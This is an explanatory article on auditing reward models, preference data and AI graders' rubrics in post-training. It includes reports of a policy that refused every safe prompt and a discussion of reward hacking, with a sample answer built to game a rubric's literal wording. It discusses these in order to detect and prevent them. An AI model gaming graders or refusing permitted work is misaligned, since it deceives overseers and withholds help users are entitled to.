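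DPO made answers shorter with the same preference data, so the labels alone don't make a model write longer answers. But DPO learns only from the responses in the dataset. If these were shorter than the starting model's usual answers, imitating the preferred ones could have shortened its answers regardless of the raters' preferences about length.

The policy's longer answers don't show that the instruction failed. NVIDIA asked raters to penalise unnecessary text, not all long answers, and nobody measured how much of the added text was unnecessary. A policy trained without the instruction might have written even more.

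### An audit with paired responses

A team can investigate such a case by testing the reward model and the policy on examples that depend on one instruction. The procedure below combines checks from the studies above with some additions, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. Pick an instruction and write down what a model that had learned it should do, including where the instruction doesn't apply.
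2. Write pairs of responses that differ only in the relevant property.
3. Score the pairs with the reward model.
4. Give the same prompts to the policy and to the model it started from.
5. Trace any fault back to its source.

The pairs should be as similar as possible. These examples test the rules about uncertainty and length.

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win the next men's football World Cup? | Brazil will win it. | Brazil may win it. | B |
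| Who won the men's football World Cup in 2022? | Argentina won it. | Argentina may have won it. | A |
| What is the capital of Finland? | Helsinki. | Helsinki. Capitals are a fascinating subject. | A |
| How do I make a hard-boiled egg that peels easily? | Boil it for ten minutes. | Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in iced water. | B |

The first two rows have to be tested together. A reward model that scores hedged answers higher would get the first right and the second wrong, while one that penalises all hedging would do the reverse. The last two rows likewise separate useless text from useful text. A team that tested only padding might not notice that its reward model had learned to prefer short answers regardless of what they leave out.

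Each instruction needs perhaps 100 pairs on varied subjects, including some with answers as long as those the policy usually writes. The team should also include pairs whose two answers say the same thing in different words, such as "Brazil will win it" and "Brazil is going to win it". If the reward model's scores differ as much within these pairs as within the test pairs, it is responding to wording rather than to uncertainty.

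Mu and colleagues used a similar check before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they compared an ideal response with three worse ones and counted how often the reward model scored a worse one higher. They also subtracted the ideal response's score from the others to compare results across prompts. This check takes much less time than training a policy. For the model that refused everything, it could have revealed the problem in advance if the team had included refusals among the worse responses to safe prompts.

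The policy needs a separate test because the reward model's scores may not predict how it behaves. The team should collect several answers to each prompt and have people record whether each answer hedges or contains padding, without telling them which model wrote it. To check refusals, the team can use XSTest, a public set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Results can vary a lot during reinforcement learning, so Mu and colleagues averaged theirs over five versions of the model saved near the end of training.

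Testing the starting model shows whether training changed the behaviour. It can also reveal changes that nobody requested in the instructions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but noticeably less closely after post-training.

Suppose an audit with 100 prompts per row gives these results (the numbers are invented).

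| Test | Reward model right | Policy right | Starting model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty on open questions | 94% | 92% | 60% |
| Answers settled questions plainly | 52% | 50% | 90% |
| Avoids padding | 88% | 55% | 75% |

The first two rows show a model that learned to hedge but not when to hedge. On settled questions, the reward model scored 52% on 100 pairs, with a standard error of 5 points, so it may be no better than chance. Training made the policy much worse at these questions than the starting model, and the reward model is the most likely cause.

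The result for padding is different, because the reward model usually recognised it but the policy still added it. Perhaps the policy's padding doesn't look like the team's examples. To find out, the team can delete the sentences that users don't need from the policy's answers and score both versions. If the reward model scores the original answers higher, it has a fault that the first test missed.

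### Tracing a fault to its source

The trace runs backwards from the policy to the instructions. At each step, the team checks whether the fault was already there.

| What the team finds | Likely source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model scores the policy's answers higher without the fault, but the policy keeps the fault | Optimiser | Train for longer, use more prompts of this kind or change the penalty for drifting from the starting model |
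| The reward model favours the fault, and few training pairs test this property | Data | Collect more pairs, including cases where the instruction doesn't apply |
| Many pairs test it, and the labels contradict a clear instruction | Rater | Retrain the raters and have them judge the pairs again |
| Many pairs test it, and the raters followed the instruction or found none that applied | Clause | Rewrite the instruction and pilot it on new raters |

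If the labels are correct and plentiful but the reward model still favours the fault, the team should check whether another property usually occurs with the one it is testing. For example, if correct answers in the data are nearly always longer, the reward model may have learned to use length as a sign of correctness. Pairs in which the shorter answer is correct would help to separate length from correctness.

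The sources can also overlap. Raters who favoured the US hotline may have had no instruction about location. That would make the clause the source, but a more attentive rater might have noticed the problem without such an instruction. The team can ask the raters which sentence they relied on, as in a pilot, and should do so soon after the labelling, before they forget or invent a reason.

To trace why NVIDIA's policy gives longer answers, an editor would first remove unnecessary text from a few hundred REINFORCE answers. If the reward model scored the edited versions higher, NVIDIA should look at the optimiser. If it scored them lower, NVIDIA should next find preference pairs whose responses were equally correct but differed in length, and check which response raters chose. If raters mostly chose the longer one despite needless text, their justifications might show whether they overlooked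 the rule or put the preference for explanations first.

A diagnosis is a guess until a repair confirms it, so the team should change one thing, train again and repeat the same tests. It should also add some new pairs, in case the repair works only on the old ones. When OpenAI corrected its refusal data, a single change in the mix of responses stopped the model from refusing everything, which was convincing evidence for the diagnosis.

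Tests with paired responses find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. A team can look for others by starting from the preference labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of preferences into a short list of written principles that people can inspect for unintended biases. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson, 2025) also aims to learn readable descriptions of preference data. A team could compare such a list with its instructions and test the model for any principle that appears only in the list, such as "prefer the longer answer".

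### Isolating the effect of the wording

An audit can locate a fault, but showing what would have happened under different instructions requires an experiment in which only the wording changes. Suppose a team wants to know whether the condition in the rule about uncertainty makes a difference. It randomly divides its raters into three groups that all judge the same 2,000 pairs.

| Group | Instruction about uncertainty |
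|---|---|
| A | Prefer the response that expresses uncertainty only if the question has no definite answer. |
| B | Prefer the response that expresses uncertainty. |
| C | The same as group A |

The rest of the instructions, the screens, the training and the rules for combining votes all stay the same. Group C shows how much the results vary when different people follow identical instructions. Without it, the team might mistake an ordinary difference between groups of raters for an effect of the wording.

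The team then trains several reward models on each group's labels, using the same settings but different random orders of the data. It trains a policy with each reward model and runs the paired tests on every policy. Suppose the policies needlessly hedge on 12% of settled questions with group A's labels, 15% with group C's and 41% with group B's. The 29-point difference between A and B is much larger than the 3-point difference between A and C, so leaving out the condition probably caused most of it. If A and B differed by only 4 points, the team couldn't tell the effect from ordinary variation.

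The pairs have to include enough cases that depend on the condition. If the team made such cases half of the sample, it would learn how strong the effect can be, but not how strong it is in ordinary data, so it should choose the proportion based on which of these it wants to know.

With three raters per pair in each group, the experiment needs 18,000 judgements. At four minutes each, that is 1,200 hours of rating, which a company that already employs hundreds of raters can afford. The team can save computing time by training only the reward models first. If the reward models' scores on the paired tests don't differ between groups, training the policies probably won't reveal much.

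None of the studies above ran this whole experiment. Röttger and colleagues randomly gave raters different instructions about hate speech, but measured only their labels. Kern and colleagues covered more of the process by training classifiers on the results, but classifiers are a simpler kind of model, and the study randomised the layout of the task, not the instructions. Skywork changed the guidelines together with other information, and OpenAI corrected its refusal data instead of collecting new data under a clearer instruction.

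An experiment on one rule measures the effect of that rule only. Adding a condition about uncertainty could have a large effect while a rule about tone has almost none, perhaps because raters already agree about tone. A team that can't test every rule should start with those that reverse what raters would otherwise choose, because those rules can change the most ratings.

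## Giving the rubric to an AI grader

A language model can also read a rubric and score responses. People may still write the rubric, check the scores or supply the choices the grader has to match. Teams can write much more specific criteria for a model because it can read a new rubric for every prompt, while human raters need one they can remember across thousands of prompts.

### From a criterion to a reward

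*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that Huawei built for questions about images. Language models write a rubric for each question, using human answers where the team trusts them. Each criterion has a statement to check, a reference answer, a weight and a label of essential or additional. The weight is 3 if an omission or error makes the response wrong, 2 if the content makes the response much more useful, and 1 if the content is a helpful extra.

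An AI grader scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion three times, and the pipeline keeps the median. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, as with human ratings, but each question has its own criteria and weights.

Suppose a user uploads a chart of monthly rainfall and asks which month was wettest and how much more rain fell then than in the driest month. Four invented responses are:

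- A: "October. It had 110 mm, 80 mm more than April's 30 mm."
- B: "October, with about 75 mm more than the driest month."
- C: "November. It had 110 mm, 80 mm more than April's 30 mm."
- D: "July, with 20 mm more than the driest month."

| Criterion | Reference | Type | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wettest month | October | Essential | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
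| Gives the difference | 80 mm | Essential | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| States both readings | 110 mm and 30 mm | Additional | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | | | 8 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 |

For B's difference, the grader might give 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in its three runs, so the median is 0.5 and B's reward is 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 4.5. C names the wrong month but still gets a higher reward than B.

Yu and colleagues therefore use both the essential criteria and the reward to build preference pairs for DPO. The chosen response must get full credit on most essential criteria and half credit on no more than one. The rejected response must fail an essential criterion or get half credit on at least two. The two responses' rewards must also differ by a minimum amount, which was 5 in the team's tests of this rule. In the example, only A and D form a valid pair. The rewards of C and D also differ by 5, so without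 the rule about essential criteria the policy would learn to prefer C, a well-explained wrong answer. When the team removed that rule, the trained model's average score on the team's in-house benchmark fell from 61.0 to 58.4.

A fixed minimum difference can exclude questions with few criteria, because rewards grow with the number of criteria. If a rubric's weights add up to only 4, no two responses can differ by the required 5, so the question produces no training pairs. Dividing each reward by the total weight would avoid this.

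Training on pairs selected with rubrics raised the model's average on three tests of diagrams, charts and scientific reasoning from 81.1 to 82.7, while training on pairs selected only by outcome lowered it to 75.8. Rubrics also raised a 30-billion-parameter grader's average on five preference benchmarks from 71.7 to 74.8. But the rubrics contained reference answers, which may have helped the grader more than the criteria did.

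### Reference answers and rubrics in legal work

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, tested reference answers and rubrics separately on Chinese legal tasks. To build the benchmark, they had annotators with legal knowledge write a rubric for each task. A program scored responses it could check mechanically, such as predicted prison sentences, and a commercial language model scored the others. People then checked every pair of responses against the rubric, and the team kept only the pairs where the checkers agreed with the automatic preference. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with each other 79% of the time and with the automatic preference 80% of the time. This agreement is evidence that the rubrics were clear, but because everyone followed the same rubrics, it isn't evidence that they rewarded good legal work.

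The researchers then had AI graders choose the better response in each pair. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Grader | Question and responses only | With a reference answer | With a rubric that the grader wrote first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 86.1 | 78.2 |

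Reference answers helped every grader, but writing a rubric first made little difference to most of them and made Kimi K2.5 much worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models wrote generic criteria such as clarity and completeness, whereas the legal annotators named specific legal issues. The comparison doesn't include the annotators' rubrics, so it can't confirm this. The comparison also somewhat favours reference answers, because the annotators used the same answers to write the rubrics used to set the correct labels. Still, a team that has a reliable answer should give it to the grader before writing more criteria.

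### Learning rubrics from raters' choices

Raters can also shape a rubric without writing it. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to choose between long research reports. Before starting, each rater had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs.

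The guidelines described four qualities: alignment with what the user needs, usefulness, completeness and coherence. The team set no fixed weights because it wanted to learn how people trade these qualities off. But it also told raters to follow a priority order, from alignment down to coherence, when the qualities conflicted. A rater who followed this order strictly would have few trade-offs left to make, so the raters' choices may partly reflect the team's priorities.

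At least three raters judged each of the 5,651 pairs. At the recommended 10 to 15 minutes per pair, that is roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours of work. The team used the choices to train a model that writes a rubric for any new question:

1. The model reads a research question and writes eight candidate rubrics with weighted criteria.
2. An AI grader scores both reports from 1 to 10 on every criterion.
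3. A program calculates each report's weighted average under each rubric.
4. A rubric earns 1 point if the report that raters preferred has the higher average, and loses 1 point otherwise. It also earns up to 4 points for its quality, as rated by another model, and loses a point if its format is invalid.
5. Reinforcement learning makes rubrics with high rewards more likely.

The raters also wrote a short reason for each choice, but the team used these reasons only for quality control. The next table shows how often the report that most raters preferred got the higher score under each rubric, on pairs kept out of training.

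| Rubric | Matches the raters' majority |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| Written for each question by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Written for each question by Qwen3-30B, untrained | 58.5% |
| The same model, trained only on the quality rating | 61.5% |
| The same model, trained only on raters' choices | 64.8% |
| The same model, trained on both | 65.7% |

The test set has about 565 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the last two are too close to rank. The general rubric did no better than chance, but this doesn't show that general rubrics are useless, because the rubric came from another project and the team had kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the pairs hard to tell apart. The team didn't test the raters' own guidelines as a rubric, which would have shown whether instructions written for people work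 for a model.

Two raters agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper limit for the model. That limit is probably too low, because the labels are majority votes. Suppose each rater independently picks the better report 83% of the time. Two raters then agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of pairs, but a majority vote of three is right 92% of the time, so a perfect grader would match 92% of the labels.

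The learned rubrics also worked better as rewards. A research agent trained with them scored 49.3 on a benchmark of 100 research questions. The same agent scored 43.4 when trained with GPT-5's rubrics, 42.9 with the general rubric and 41.8 with no such training. An AI judge graded all the agent's reports, so it is unknown whether people would see the same improvement.

### When detailed guidelines help a model

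Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, gave models the guidelines that human annotators had used to mark names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in medical abstracts. These tasks have agreed correct answers and don't involve preferences. On one set of disease names, the guidelines raised GPT-5's F1 score from 0.46 to 0.73. On a set with diseases and chemicals, where GPT-5 already scored 0.80 without guidelines, they raised it only to 0.85.

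The researchers then had the model revise the guidelines, much as a team does after a pilot. The model annotated ten documents, and a program checked the results against the correct annotations to find the most common kind of error. The model compared these errors with cases it had got right, wrote one general rule with an exception, and added it to the guidelines. The process stopped when a revision brought no improvement.

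In one case, GPT-5 missed general disease terms in lists of a patient's symptoms. A new rule reduced these omissions in the ten documents from seven to one, but it also led the model to mark some phrases wrongly. On 100 other documents, revising the guidelines typically raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03. The original guidelines therefore accounted for most of the model's performance, and ten documents may be too few to reveal all the common errors.

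More guidance didn't help in *AIR*, a 2025 study of preference data by He, Zhang and colleagues. They had Llama 3.1 70B score responses from 0 to 9 using six prompts. For each prompt, they built preference pairs from the scores, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and averaged its results on five benchmarks.

| What the grader had to do | Trained model's average |
|---|---|
| (Model before this training) | 34.0 |
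| Score one response, without guidelines | 43.5 |
| Score two responses together, without guidelines | 41.5 |
| The same, with guidelines | 41.3 |
| The same, with explanations but no guidelines | 41.8 |
| The same, with guidelines and explanations | 41.2 |
| The same, with explanations and questions written for the task | 40.3 |

The largest difference is between scoring one response and scoring two together. He and colleagues suggest that two responses at once may overload the grader. They didn't add guidelines to the single-response prompt, so the study doesn't show whether guidelines would make single-response scoring worse.

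Their guidelines also contained little information. They described a score of 6 or 7 as a strong response with minor room for improvement, and a 4 or 5 as an adequate one with some notable gaps, which a model would probably assume without being told. The medical guidelines contained conventions that GPT-5 couldn't have guessed, such as which general terms count as diseases. A rule like NVIDIA's preference for the shorter of two equal responses is closer to the medical guidelines, because a grader wouldn't know the team's preference without it.

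*AIR* used a much smaller model to write the task-specific questions and instructed the grader to base its score partly on the number of "yes" answers. In the published example, one question asks whether a summary is accurate, and three others ask whether it is clear, complete and concise. Counting the answers gives accuracy no more weight than concision. The drop in performance therefore shows the risk of using a poor checklist and isn't evidence against checklists in general.

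### Which rules carry over from human raters

These studies support some of the rules for human raters and suggest changes to others. The table also relies on judgement, because no study has tested the same set of rules on both people and models.

| Rule for human raters | With an AI grader |
|---|---|
| Put one quality in each criterion | Keep |
| State where a rule stops | Keep |
| Pilot the rubric on a gold set and revise it | Keep, and use new items for the final test |
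| Randomise the order of two responses | Judge the pair in both orders and average the results |
| Keep the rubric short enough to remember | Relax, but leave out anything that adds no information |
| Limit working hours | Drop |
| Measure agreement between raters | Measure the grader's agreement with people |

Lv and colleagues limited raters to 30 pairs a day and flagged any pair that took less than three minutes, to avoid fatigue and skimming. A model needs neither precaution, though a very long prompt may still make it less accurate.

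Repeated scores from one model are not like votes from different people, because they can remove random slips but not a consistent misreading. A grader's agreement with itself is therefore poor evidence that the rubric is clear. In *AIR*, a single scoring run without randomness gave better training results than the average of five random runs.

The exact wording of a criterion matters more when the grader is a model. In Lv and colleagues' pipeline, criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and the scoring prompt tells the grader to judge only how well a report matches the description, without adjusting for whether it describes a strength or a fault. "Omits the cost of the project", with a weight of −2, correctly lowers the score of a report that leaves out the cost. If someone writes "Includes the cost of the project" with the same weight, good reports lose points. A person would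 probably notice the mistake, but this grader is told not to correct it.

Models can also be sensitive to phrasing, as people are. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Fonseca and Cohen that found models' use of guidelines unreliable when the structure changed or the wording was ambiguous. A team can test several wordings on the same gold set far more cheaply with a model than with people. It should repeat the test when it switches graders, because the new model may apply the rubric differently.

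To check a grader one criterion at a time, a team needs pairs of responses in which one is known to be better on that criterion. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) created such pairs by telling an AI agent to be, for example, warm in one conversation and cold in another. The grader scores each conversation separately and passes only if the warm one gets a higher score. A tie counts as a failure because equal scores can't help a developer choose between two agents.

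The agent didn't always behave as told, so the researchers had two models filter out pairs without a visible difference. Both models had played the agent in some of the conversations. In a sample of 150 pairs, people agreed with 73% of the intended labels before filtering and with 85% of those that passed the filter. However, the filter keeps only pairs that the two models judged as intended, so the test may miss cases that confuse AI graders but not people.

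### When a policy meets the wording of a rubric

A policy trained on rubric scores learns to do whatever the grader rewards, which may differ from what the rubric's writer wanted. Lv and colleagues mention this risk, known as reward hacking, but neither they nor Yu and colleagues measured how often a trained policy exploited its rubric.

Lv and colleagues' results include a milder, measured case in which the policy is the model that writes rubrics. When they trained it only on the quality rating, another model judged its rubrics against a written standard of clear structure, broad coverage, sound logic and relevance to the question. A rubric can meet this standard and still give the worse report a higher score, because the rating never involves the reports. This training raised agreement with raters' choices from 58.5% to 61.5%, about half the improvement from training on the choices themselves.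 It did not widen the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected reports relative to their variation (the effect size was 0.31 before training and 0.30 after). Training on raters' choices increased the effect size to 0.38.

A team can look for such gaps before training by writing the laziest answer that would get full marks. For the rainfall rubric, it might be "The wettest month was October or November, with 80 mm more than the driest", followed by the readings for all 12 months. A literal grader could give this answer full marks on all three criteria, although it doesn't settle which month was wettest. Changing the first criterion to "Names October and no other month" fixes that. Adding a criterion with a weight of −1, "Lists readings that the user doesn't need", penalizes the unneeded readings.

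The team can't anticipate every such answer, so people should also read some of the highest-scoring responses during training. Bad responses can score well, as OpenAI's policy that refused every safe prompt showed. If people reject a response that the grader scored highly, the team should find out which criterion earned the points, rewrite that criterion and rescore the earlier responses. This is easier than with human labels because the grader can rescore thousands of responses.
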